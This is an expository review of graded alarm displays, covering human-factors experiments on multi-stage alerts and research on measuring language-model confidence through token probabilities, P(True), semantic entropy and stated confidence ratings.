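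With the three-stage alarm, the best policy is to respond only to red. A person who does this repairs 2 good containers and misses 16 faulty ones, for a total of 18 errors. With the four-stage alarm, a person can follow the same policy or also respond to amber, repairing 11 good containers and missing 7 faulty ones. Both policies produce 18 errors because exactly half the containers flagged amber are faulty.

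The four-stage group came close to this minimum, but Wiczorek and colleagues noticed that the group treated yellow much like green and so didn't use all four stages. The group may have reduced the display to a binary alarm with its threshold between yellow and amber. If so, an actual binary alarm with that threshold should work just as well.

The same three researchers tested this idea in a follow-up published in 2020. They assigned 60 students to four groups and analyzed data from 59. Three groups used the same alarms as before, and the fourth used a binary alarm with the stricter threshold, which sounded for the containers that the four-stage display marks red or amber. Under equal penalties, the fewest possible errors are therefore again 18 (11 unnecessary repairs and 7 misses).

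The students who used the stricter alarm all responded to the alarms and ignored the green lights consistently, which is the policy that gives 18 errors. They therefore all made the same number of each kind of error. They missed significantly fewer faulty containers than any other group. The difference between the groups in how many good containers they repaired fell just short of statistical significance ($p = 0.058$).

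People missed the fewest faults with the stricter alarm, even though it fails to flag 7 in 30 and the other alarms fail to flag only 1. As with the cargo inspectors, an alert prevents a miss only if someone acts on it, and the stricter alarm's PPV of about 0.7 was high enough that everyone responded to every alert. A person who uses the three-stage alarm in the best way misses 16 faulty containers, because it groups the containers that the four-stage alarm marks amber with the yellow ones, and the group as a whole is not worth repairing. With the four-stage alarm, people could get down to 7 misses by responding to every amber alert. About half of them responded to nearly all of the amber alerts, and 10 out of 14 ignored nearly all of the yellow ones.

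The researchers also calculated d′ for the person and the alarm together, based on the repairs the person made. It was highest with the stricter binary alarm. It was significantly higher with the four-stage alarm than with the liberal binary one, but the three-stage alarm showed no significant advantage over the liberal binary one. The same calculation, using the estimated errors from the earlier experiment, gave a d′ of about 0.6 with the liberal binary alarm, 1.2 with three stages and 1.6 with four. The detector's own d′ was 1.7, and a person who always obeyed the alarm would have matched it, so the difference shows how much information people lost.

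So grades helped people, but a better-placed single threshold helped them more. This conclusion holds only for some penalties. Suppose the penalty for a miss is $k$ times the penalty for an unnecessary repair. A person who responds to every alarm incurs a total penalty of $39 + k$ with the liberal alarm and $11 + 7k$ with the stricter one, so the stricter alarm is better only while $k$ is below about 4.7. When $k$ is 10, the totals are 49 and 81.

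A four-stage display includes the thresholds of both binary alarms, so an operator who follows the best policy never does worse with it than with either alarm, whatever the penalties. It is less certain that people would change their policy to suit the penalties, because the students faced only one set of penalties and had no reason to change their policy.

The researchers doubt that designers would adopt the stricter alarm in many places, since designers might be held responsible for every event it missed. They recommend the four-stage alarm as a compromise. Designers might still adopt the stricter alarm for patient monitoring in hospitals, where a worsening condition will often cross the stricter threshold a little later, so the alarm is delayed rather than missed. Operators could also set the threshold themselves, but few experiments have tested this.

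### A cockpit display that did not help

Wickens and Colcombe found much weaker support for adding grades. In each of two experiments, 12 student pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor inside a rectangle, as a stand-in for flying, while watching a small map of nearby aircraft. A new aircraft appeared every 10 seconds, and about half were on course for a conflict. The pilots clicked on any aircraft they judged would come too close. Each pilot used both a binary and a three-stage alarm, with visual and spoken alerts, and with easy and difficult versions of the joystick task.

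In the first experiment, the binary alarm made 10 false alarms and 10 misses in 80 cases. In the second, it had a lower threshold and made 16 false alarms and 4 misses.

The three-stage alarm did not make the pilots faster or more accurate overall in either experiment. In the first, their tracking error was about 7% higher with it, mostly because of the visual version. They responded somewhat faster with the graded alarm when tracking was easy but more slowly when it was difficult. In the second experiment, when tracking was difficult, the visual version again slowed them down and the graded alarm made them less accurate at detecting conflicts. These slower and less accurate responses came when the workload was high, which is when Bustamante and Bliss's students gained the most.

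The alert counts suggest that the results differed partly because the grades in the chemical plant, unlike those in the cockpit task, set apart a group of alerts that people could trust much more than the binary alarm. The plant's red stage was right 88% of the time, compared with 43% for the binary alarm.

| Alerts | Share true, first experiment | Share true, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Binary alarm | 0.78 | 0.72 |
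| Top stage of graded alarm | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Middle stage of graded alarm | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| All aircraft in the graded condition | 0.57 | 0.52 |

In the second experiment, the top stage of the graded alarm was no more reliable than the binary alarm. The middle stage was right about as often as a guess based on the base rate, so it interrupted the pilots while giving them little information about whether there was a conflict. The binary alarm was also right more than 70% of the time, so the pilots had little reason to start ignoring it, and there was no serious cry-wolf effect for the graded alarm to correct.

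The pilots also had good information besides the alarm. They could watch the aircraft on the map and wait for the situation to become clearer, and they typically took about 9 seconds to respond. Their d′ for conflicts averaged 1.9 in the first experiment and 3.4 in the second, compared with about 1.3 to 1.5 for the alarms. A grade adds little when the detector is less accurate than the person using it. Wickens and Colcombe told the pilots that the alarm was imperfect but do not report telling them how often each stage was right.

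Wiczorek and Manzey question whether this was a likelihood alarm, because its stages indicated different distances between aircraft. That is a fair objection to treating the experiments as a general test of likelihood alarms, but the results are still relevant to displays that combine likelihood and distance.

Lowering the threshold seems to have helped. Pilots in the second experiment, where the alarm gave more false alarms and missed fewer conflicts, tracked better and detected conflicts more accurately than those in the first. In the chemical plant, the stricter alarm was the successful one. A difference in PPV may explain this, since the plant's liberal alarm had a PPV of 0.43, while the cockpit alarm's stayed above 0.7 after the change. Wickens and Colcombe warn against extending their result to rare events, and they could not fully explain why the pilots' accuracy improved so much.

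### Telling soldiers how reliable an aid is

A system can also state its reliability separately from its alerts. Researchers at the University of Toronto and Defence R&D Canada, including Wang, Jamieson, Hollands and Neyedli, studied this with a simulated aid for telling friends from enemies. Bryant's *Combat Identification (15au)* (2009) summarises three of their experiments.

In the real device, a unit on the soldier's rifle sends a laser signal, and transponders on friendly soldiers' helmets reply to it. A reply identifies a friend, but if there is no reply, the person might be an enemy, a civilian, or a friend whose transponder is missing or broken. "No reply" therefore works like one stage of a graded alarm, and its PPV is the share of enemies among people who do not reply.

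The researchers measured how much participants relied on the aid by how readily they shot. The rule for placing a threshold applies here, with an enemy as the event and the soldier's own view of the target as the evidence. Suppose that 80% of those who do not reply are enemies and, for simplicity, that shooting a friend is as bad as failing to shoot an enemy. The soldier should then shoot if what he sees is more than a quarter as likely for an enemy as for a friend (0.2 divided by 0.8). If only 60% are enemies, the ratio has to be above two thirds. A participant who shoots more readily than this relies too much on the missing reply, and one who is more reluctant relies too little. This measure has an advantage over a questionnaire because it compares what people do with what they should do at a given level of reliability.

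In the first experiment, people who believed the aid was reliable tended to trust it, and those who trusted it tended to rely on it. However, their beliefs about its reliability did not correlate strongly with how much they relied on it. They also had difficulty estimating the reliability for themselves. When the researchers told them the true figure, their trust and reliance became more appropriate. These results give a reason to doubt that people will always learn a PPV well enough from experience, and they support telling people the measured rates, as Bustamante and Bliss did.

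The second experiment varied how the aid was activated and what form its feedback took. These changes affected how much people trusted the aid but generally not how much they relied on it. A designer who asks users only whether they trust a display could therefore misjudge how much they will rely on it.

The third experiment compared ways of showing the aid's reliability. One version used a graphic that dimmed and broke up as reliability fell, and another showed reliability as a proportion on a continuous scale. The experiment also varied whether this information was part of the signal that identified the target or appeared separately. People distinguished friends from enemies better with the fading graphic, and they relied on the aid more appropriately when a single display showed both its identification and its reliability.

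## Confidence read from a model's probabilities and repeated answers

Every graded alarm starts from an evidence score, which the designer divides into levels using two or more thresholds. Whoever runs a language model can compute several numbers that might serve as this score, without having the model describe its confidence in prose. The simplest is the probability of the tokens in the model's answer. They can also ask the model whether its answer is true and read the probability of the word "True", or ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree.

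### The probability of an answer's tokens

The probability of an answer $y$ to a question $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its $n$ tokens, each given the text before it:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(y_i \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1})$$

This product shrinks as answers get longer. Five tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give 0.59, and ten give 0.35. If the product were used as an evidence score, a full sentence would look more doubtful than a one-word answer with the same content.

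Length normalization removes this effect. The usual form, which *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) describes, averages the logarithms of the token probabilities. Converting the average back into a probability gives

$$\exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln P(y_i \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1})\right)$$

which is 0.9 for both answers. But averaging can hide the token that matters. Suppose nine tokens of an answer have a probability of 0.99 and the tenth, a surname, has 0.3. The product is 0.27, but the normalized score is 0.88, because the nine predictable tokens outweigh the one that makes the answer right or wrong.

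Neither version solves the problem that an answer's probability is split among its different wordings. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". If 90% of a model's answers would name Washington, but in three phrasings with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, the most likely string scores only 0.4.

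Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic avoided this problem by using multiple-choice questions. The prompt lists the options and the model answers with a letter, so each answer is a single token. In this format, their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated on a wide range of questions. But both accuracy and calibration got worse when they replaced the last option with "none of the above". Also, most people who use a chatbot don't supply a list of possible answers.

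### The probability of "True"

For open questions, Kadavath and colleagues used a second prompt. After the model answered a question, they showed it the question again with its "proposed answer" and two options, (A) True and (B) False. They then read the probability the model gave to (A), which they call P(True), rather than letting it write a reply. The choice is between the same two tokens however the model worded its answer.

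P(True) is still the probability of a piece of text, so its calibration has to be measured. With no worked examples in the prompt, it was poorly calibrated and mostly close to 0.5. Adding examples improved its calibration more than its AUROC. Showing the model five of its own answers before asking about one of them also helped, at least for short answers. Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right much more often than the model's answers overall.

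The models had more trouble judging their own answers than judging those of smaller models. One probable reason is that a model is less likely to generate a wrong answer it can easily distinguish from a right one, so the wrong answers it does generate are the hardest for it to detect.

The same researchers trained a model to predict, from the question alone, whether it would answer correctly. After training on trivia, its predictions had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions but only 0.61 on a story-completion task. So this detector, like the alarm moved to a plant where faults are rare, must be tested again when the type of question changes.

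*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compares a True/False check with answer probabilities on a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B. On a set of school science questions, the True/False check had the best Brier score (lower is better) at 0.36, compared with 0.43 for the length-normalized log-probability and 0.58 for the summed one. All three did worse than giving every answer a 50% chance of being correct, which would have scored 0.25.

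### Agreement among repeated answers

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) examines confabulations, which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary, because irrelevant details such as the random seed determine them. For example, when asked the same question about the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, G12D. Because the answers vary in this way, repeating the question should expose confabulations.

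Their method samples ten answers. A program then compares the answers in pairs and puts two of them in the same cluster if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" end up together. If $p_c$ is the share of answers in cluster $c$, the semantic entropy is

$$SE = -\sum_{c} p_c \ln p_c$$

If ten answers form clusters of 7, 2 and 1 by meaning, the three entropy terms are 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23, which add up to 0.80 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms). The entropy is 0 if all ten answers have the same meaning and 2.30 if all ten have different meanings. Self-consistency, a simpler measure, is the share of samples that give the most common answer, which is 0.7 here.

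The full version of semantic entropy weights the clusters by token probabilities. The version above only counts answers, so it works even if a service returns only text, and it performed about as well. Across 30 combinations of tasks and models, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for the entropy of the exact strings and 0.70 for P(True). Under the normal-curve assumptions, 0.79 corresponds to a d′ of about 1.1, so the detector was clearly useful but weaker than the one in the chemical plant.

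Deciding which answers mean the same thing takes some judgement. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The program put these in separate clusters, which made a correct answer look uncertain.

Longer texts are harder still because a paragraph makes many claims. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write short biographies of 21 people and extracted 150 factual claims from them. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. The semantic entropy of the answers gave each claim a score. Scoring claims separately is one way to define the event that an alarm for generated text should detect, and this method did better than asking the model whether each claim was likely to be true.

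A semantic entropy of 0.80 is not a probability of error, but a designer could set thresholds on the entropy scale and count how many answers in each band are right, as with the containers. Those counts would apply only to the settings used to measure them, because a higher temperature produces more varied answers. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) appears to compare results from different settings in one example. A model with half a billion parameters chose option D with a token entropy of 0.000 bits, which means that it gave the other options almost no probability, yet five samples came out as D, A, B, D and C. Sampling from the first distribution would have produced D nearly every time, so the five samples presumably came from a different temperature or prompt. The paper instead presents the difference as uncertainty that token probabilities fail to reveal.

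### Errors that repeat

Semantic entropy compares a model's answers only with one another. As *Semantic Energy* (2025) explains, it therefore reflects how likely a response is relative to the model's other responses, not how likely it is to be true. If the training text repeats a misconception often enough, all ten samples may repeat it too, giving an entropy of 0, the same as for a well-known fact. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only to detect arbitrary errors.

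*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines a self-consistent error as a wrong answer that keeps the same meaning in all 15 further samples. According to *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 for detecting other errors but only 0.46 for self-consistent errors. The low figure follows almost from the definition, because a self-consistent error has the lowest possible entropy and so can never score higher than a right answer. Neither more samples nor a different threshold would change this.

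How much this matters depends on how many errors are of this kind. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions chosen because many people get them wrong, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found an AUROC of only 0.58 for semantic entropy. Average entropy was higher for wrong answers (0.115) than for right ones (0.060), but both were close to zero, which would mean complete agreement.

A model's repeated answers can also agree and be wrong on questions that don't involve popular misconceptions. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, with 50 samples per question. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, the largest model reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of cases. Its majority answer was right in only 52% of those cases, compared with 48% of all cases.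 A display stage that meant "at least 80% agreement" would therefore be nearly as useless as the yellow light on the three-stage alarm.

The smaller GPT-4.1 mini did better as a detector. It was right slightly more often on the same questions, its repeated answers agreed less, and 36% of its high-agreement answers were wrong. The participants wrote their own prompts and did not record which version of each model they used, so Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with known versions. The larger model again showed more agreement without being more accurate. Shuffling the options showed that some of the agreement came from the models favouring certain positions in the list, regardless of the answers' content.

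Ding also ran an exploratory check on three Claude models and found that models from the two companies chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain, at least for the smaller models. Asking a second model may therefore do little to reveal repeated errors, just as Sorkin and Woods's operator adds little by only rereading the same gauge.

Token probabilities may still contain some information when the samples all agree. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examines only answers that a model gave a probability of at least 0.95. Among these, self-consistency was little better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.54 for Mistral-7B and 0.52 for Qwen-8B. The entropy of the model's final token probabilities, which depends on how the small remaining probability is spread over other tokens, reached 0.69 and 0.73. This is a better signal, but still a weak one.

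### What post-training does to the scores

Two plots in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made this problem widely known. OpenAI took multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test that covers 57 subjects, and sorted the model's probabilities for the options A to D into bins. For the pre-trained model, the share of right answers in each bin was close to the probability. After post-training, the gap between the two was much larger.

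Kadavath and colleagues had seen the same poor calibration in a model trained with human feedback. This did not surprise them, because reinforcement learning concentrates a model's probability on whatever earns the most reward. Raising the temperature to 2.5 largely repaired the calibration on three tests. On a question with two options, this change turns a probability of 0.97 into 0.80. It was an early case of recalibration, which adjusts a score to fit the record of right and wrong answers.

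Post-training usually changes both the model's parameters and the format of the conversation. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) separated these two changes. They tested three versions of six open-weight models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU questions: the base model, the instruction-tuned model with a plain prompt, and the instruction-tuned model with its chat template, which marks each message as the user's or the assistant's. The table shows their results averaged over the six models.

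| Version | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 68% | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Instruction-tuned, plain prompt | 72% | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Instruction-tuned, chat template | 73% | 0.22 | 0.23 |

Instruction tuning accounts for most of the increase in expected calibration error (ECE), and the chat template adds a little. The increase varies widely between models. With tuning and the chat template, the ECE of the larger Llama model rose from 0.06 to 0.11, while that of the smaller Gemma model rose from 0.06 to 0.42. The Gemma model was right 58% of the time, so an ECE of 0.42 is consistent with it giving nearly every answer a probability close to 1. The average ECE of P(True) also rose, from 0.10 for the base models to 0.29 for the tuned models with the chat template.

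In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) offer a theory of which steps of instruction tuning harm calibration. They measure confidence as the share of 50 sampled answers that have the most common meaning. Suppose a base model is right only 60% of the time when this share is 70%. Training could then reduce the penalty by moving some probability away from the most common answer on all such questions. If that adjustment is easy to learn, pre-training should already have made it, and the gap should not exist. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no such adjustment is left to make. They assume that pre-training finds these adjustments, and support this with partial proofs and experiments.

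This argument depends on the pre-training penalty, which supervised fine-tuning also uses but training on rewards or preferences does not. In more than 650 experiments, base models that answered directly, even small ones, were nearly always well calibrated, whereas many post-trained models were overconfident. Among three versions of one Mistral model, the base version and the one with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the one further trained on people's preferences between pairs of responses. This suggests that preference training is the main cause of the poorer calibration, though the comparison covers only one family of models.

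P(True) also depends on where the answer appears in the chat template. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed each model a question and an answer, then asked whether the answer was correct. They placed the same answer either in the assistant's message, as if the model had written it, or in the user's message. P(True) was 16 percentage points higher on average when the answer was in the assistant's message, an effect they call ownership bias. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, would have raised confidence in the user's answers instead.

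The researchers did this for all four options of each question, so the models also had to judge answers they would not have chosen. Only one option can be right, so the four confidences should add up to 100%. The average total ranged from 198% to 315% for answers presented as the model's own and from 135% to 243% for answers presented as the user's, depending on how the researchers asked for confidence.

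Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found the same bias on open questions and in OpenAI's GPT-5.2, where P(True) rose by about 8 points. To reduce it, they suggest submitting the model's answer as though the user had written it. This lowered the ECE of P(True) by 0.10 on average across the six open models, but made almost no difference for the smaller Qwen model. A designer who uses P(True) as an evidence score therefore also needs to keep constant who appears to have given the answer, because changing this can change the score even when the answer is the same.

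### Newer models and long reasoning

Anyone can compute all of these scores for an open-weight model, but the provider of a commercial service decides whether to return token probabilities. OpenAI did not return them for GPT-4 at first, so Farquhar and colleagues used the counting version of semantic entropy. OpenAI later made them available. Published P(True) results for GPT-5.2 and Gemini suggest that OpenAI and Google have both provided token probabilities for at least some models. If a provider withdraws this access or replaces the model, a warning display that depends on token probabilities would need a new evidence score.

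Recent comparisons mostly favour repeated answers over P(True), but the results vary widely between tasks. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) tested four models, including Gemini and GPT-4o mini, on questions about tables. Methods that ask a model to judge its own answer had an average AUROC of 0.62, while methods that compare several answers, to the same prompt or to altered versions of it, averaged 0.81. Gemini's P(True) had an AUROC of 0.42, so its wrong answers tended to get higher scores than its right ones.

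*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) reports results for several types of task. On one type, semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.91, while P(True) was close to 0.55. On another, semantic entropy scored only 0.37 to 0.63, and P(True) did as well or better where the paper reports both. A designer who had measured semantic entropy only on the first type would badly overestimate how well it works on the second.

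Agreement among repeated answers seems to be less informative when models reason at length before answering. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* tested three open models. With two samples per question, agreement (self-consistency) had an AUROC of 0.71 in mathematics, 0.67 in other sciences and 0.63 in the humanities. With eight samples, these figures rose to 0.79, 0.76 and 0.71. In the sciences and humanities, a single statement of confidence did about as well as agreement across five samples, and averaging the two measures worked better than using either alone. When one model was given a fixed total number of tokens, agreement was a weaker signal across a few answers with long reasoning than across many with short reasoning.

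One possible reason is that a reasoning model considers and rejects alternatives within a single response, which removes some of the disagreement that would otherwise appear between samples. This would be harmless if the model rejected only wrong alternatives, but *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* finds that reasoning also makes the remaining errors more consistent.

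When Ding's participants told GPT-4.1 mini to reason step by step, however, the share of its high-agreement answers that were wrong fell from 39% to 28%, partly because the model got more questions right. Nakkiran and colleagues even found that base models were underconfident when they reasoned through school mathematics problems. The most common answer was almost always right, but it was only slightly more common than the next. A display that treated weak agreement as a warning would have raised many false alarms there.

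Repeated sampling also uses many more tokens when the model reasons at length. The experiments on the three open models allowed up to 60,000 tokens per response, so eight samples could use up to 480,000 tokens for one confidence score.

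## Confidence a model states about its own answers

Repeated sampling requires generating several answers to each question, and many services do not return token probabilities. Asking a model how sure it is takes little more than one extra line in the prompt and works with any service that returns text. The stated number can serve as the evidence score of a graded display only if it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones and varies enough for a designer to divide it into stages. Some recent frontier models meet both requirements on some tests, but small models mostly don't.

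### Ways of asking

The most common way to get a model to state its confidence is to ask for a number. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asks for a whole number from 0 to 100 with each multiple-choice answer. The prompt explains that 100 means complete certainty, 50 a coin flip and 25 a random guess among four options. The model returns the letter and the number in a fixed format so that a program can read both.

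Other researchers ask the model to state its confidence in words. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the model sees its earlier answer and chooses one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The prompt gives a probability range for each phrase, such as 0.8 to 0.9 for "Highly likely". Without the ranges, readers would have to supply their own, and *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) notes that people attach widely varying numbers to the same phrase. But the model, unlike a spoken likelihood alarm, generates its phrase, and nothing guarantees that the answers marked "Highly likely" are right 80% to 90% of the time.

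*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) includes a looser method, which is to ask the model to hedge within its answer if it is uncertain. Checking the hedge's calibration requires first turning it into a number.

A prompt can also make the model consider several answers. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) ask for a probability for every option of a multiple-choice question, with the probabilities adding up to 1. For open questions, Tian and colleagues (2023) proposed that the model consider its best few guesses before rating them. Considering several answers may help because a model that has written down two plausible alternatives has less reason to put 99% on the first.

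The meaning of a confidence rating depends on when the model is asked for it. One prompt in Miao and Ungar's *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) asks the model to rate its chance of solving a problem without solving it. That rating is about the problem, not a particular answer. A rating given after the answer can take that answer into account, though the model may not do so.

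Lin, Hilton and Evans introduced stated confidence as a research topic in 2022. According to ffrench-Constant and colleagues, the early results showed that models could express calibrated confidence with a suitable prompt. In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that, in models trained with human feedback, stated confidence could be better calibrated than token probabilities, though it was still too high with simple prompts. Xiong and colleagues compared several ways of prompting and sampling the same year. They found that models were often overconfident, though more capable models did somewhat better.

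### Fifteen models on ConfidenceBench

For their ConfidenceBench test, ffrench-Constant and colleagues wrote 200 multiple-choice questions and kept them private so they would not end up in training data. A quarter are about physical situations, such as what happens to a marble when someone turns over a mug with a hole in it. The others are calculations, questions about a particular word in a well-known book, and questions that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Fifteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each answered every question three times.

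The table gives their Brier scores (lower is better) and those of one human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question. GPT-5 High, Standard and Low are the same model with different amounts of reasoning. The last column gives the score a model would get by stating its average accuracy every time, which is $a(1-a)$ for accuracy $a$.

| Model | Brier score | Accuracy | Brier score for a constant rating |
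|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 | 76% | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 | 83% | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 0.105 | 71% | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 0.117 | 77% | 0.179 |
| GPT-5 High | 0.121 | 76% | 0.183 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.131 | 72% | 0.201 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.133 | 71% | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Low | 0.141 | 75% | 0.188 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.145 | 69% | 0.214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.149 | 75% | 0.190 |
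| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.183 | 71% | 0.207 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.191 | 67% | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.213 | 69% | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.227 | 61% | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.251 | 58% | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 | 55% | 0.247 |

The researchers use a baseline of 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random among four options and stating 25%. The last five models in the table scored worse. The baseline is an odd standard for a model that is right more often than a random guesser, because a model that is right 55% of the time and always states 55% is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.247, which is worse than the baseline.

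The constant rating is a fairer comparison. By that standard, the confidence numbers from Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were slightly useful, even though they fell short of the baseline. Gemini 2.5 Pro's numbers were about as useful as a constant rating, and those from Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite were less useful. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would have scored much better by stating 50% every time.

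Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, used the whole range from 0 to 100, and its answers were right more often when its stated confidence was higher. A designer would need ratings like these to set thresholds. The model was somewhat underconfident on all four kinds of question.

A good score is easier to get on a mixture of questions, because part of the task is recognising the kind of question. The volunteer got 92% of the physical questions right, 88% of the calculations, 56% of the word questions and 28% of the unknowable ones. Someone who stated these four averages as their confidence, without considering any particular answer, would score 0.157, about halfway from the constant rating's score (0.208) to the volunteer's. The same models might look considerably worse on questions that were all of a similar kind.

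Anthropic's models improved with each release, and the larger Opus models did better than the Sonnet models of the same generation. But Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse than both Gemini 2.5 models, even though it came out later. The prompt may have influenced some of the numbers. On the unknowable questions, models mostly stated 25%, the figure the prompt gives for a random guess, although they were right more often than that.

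### Hard and easy questions

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, and these large errors partly cancel out in the average. Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect when they find it in people.

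To study the effect, the researchers built a test called LifeEval, in which they could vary the difficulty without changing the topic. A typical question gives the sex and current age of an American and asks the model to guess the age at death. The model also states its confidence that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Life tables from the US Social Security Administration supply the correct probability. For a guess $k$ and a margin of $r$ years, it is

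$$p = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i\,q_i$$

where $S_i$ is the chance that the person reaches age $i$ and $q_i$ is the chance that someone who reaches that age dies at it. Each stated confidence therefore has its own correct value, and the researchers don't have to collect many answers at the same level of confidence to check it.

With a margin of one year, the models' stated confidence averaged 34%, but the true chance was below 10%. With a margin of 20 years, stated confidence was 81% and the true chance was 92%. The true chance rose by 82 percentage points between the two tasks, while stated confidence rose by only 46.

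Michael and colleagues also measured how quickly each model's overconfidence grew with difficulty. A slope of 0 means that stated confidence falls as fast as the true chance of being correct, and a slope of about 1 means that stated confidence doesn't change with difficulty. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 1.00, and its stated confidence averaged 80% whatever the margin. GPT-4o's slope was 0.60. The five models they class as reasoning models averaged 0.17, compared with 0.73 for the other six.

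Some of this advantage may come from memory, because the life tables are public. About 71% of replies from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed strong signs of using the actual tables. But Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed almost none of these signs and still had a slope of only 0.18, so memory is probably not the whole explanation.

Stated confidence that only partly follows difficulty is enough to produce the hard-easy effect. Suppose a model always states a number halfway between its true chance of being correct and 70%. It will state 50% on a hard question where the true chance is 30%, and about 83% on an easy one where the true chance is 95%. The same rule makes it overconfident on the hard question and underconfident on the easy one.

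GPT-4o answered 97% of a set of school science questions correctly and stated 92% confidence on average. On logic puzzles from a law school admission test, it answered 36% correctly but still stated 86% confidence. In a graded display, a stage for answers with about 90% confidence would therefore be trustworthy for the science questions and badly misleading for the puzzles. Moving an alarm to a plant where faults are rarer has much the same effect, because each alarm is then less likely to indicate a real fault. Difficulty also depends on the model. OpenAI's o3 answered 97% of the same puzzles correctly and was underconfident, stating 82% confidence.

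### When every answer is near the top

Five small models from the Qwen2.5 family gave 15,000 numerical confidence ratings in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026), and 13,121 of them were 90 or higher. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports the same pattern in models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, which state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage.

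If a designer made "90% or higher" the top stage of a display, it would contain 87% of the answers in the Qwen2.5 experiment. The PPV of such a large stage can't differ much from the model's overall accuracy. If $s$ is the share of answers in the top stage and $a$ is the overall accuracy, then

$$\frac{a-(1-s)}{s} \;\le\; \text{PPV} \;\le\; \frac{a}{s}$$

The upper limit applies if every right answer is in the top stage, and the lower limit if every answer outside it is right. When half of all answers are right and $s$ is 0.87, the PPV of the top stage must lie between 0.43 and 0.57, so the user learns almost nothing from seeing that stage. The chemical plant's red light was informative because it came on for only 16 of 100 containers.

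A designer could try to divide the large group with further thresholds at 95% and 99%. This helps only if the ratings within the group differ between right and wrong answers, and sometimes they are nearly all the same. When Kumaran asked Google's Gemma 4 for numerical ratings on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, more than 98% of them were exactly 100.

Rounding is a smaller problem. In machine translation, *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026) found that two models stated their confidence only in multiples of 0.1, which allows at most 11 levels. In LifeEval, 91% of the confidence ratings from models without long reasoning were multiples of 5%, compared with 61% from reasoning models. A display with three or four stages could work with 11 levels if the ratings were spread over them.

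Stated confidence bunches near the top of the scale, which also helps explain some very large overestimates of accuracy on hard questions. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports average stated confidence 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy. A gap that large is possible only if fewer than 40% of the answers are right.

### The same answer in different formats

An operator would expect an alarm to give the same grade whether it appears as a colour or as a spoken phrase. Ghosh and colleagues tested whether this holds for stated confidence. They asked for confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and a decision to answer or pass. Before running the experiment, they set a rank correlation of at least 0.60 between each pair of formats as the threshold for agreement. A correlation of 1 would mean the answers had the same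 order in both formats, and 0 would mean the orders were unrelated.

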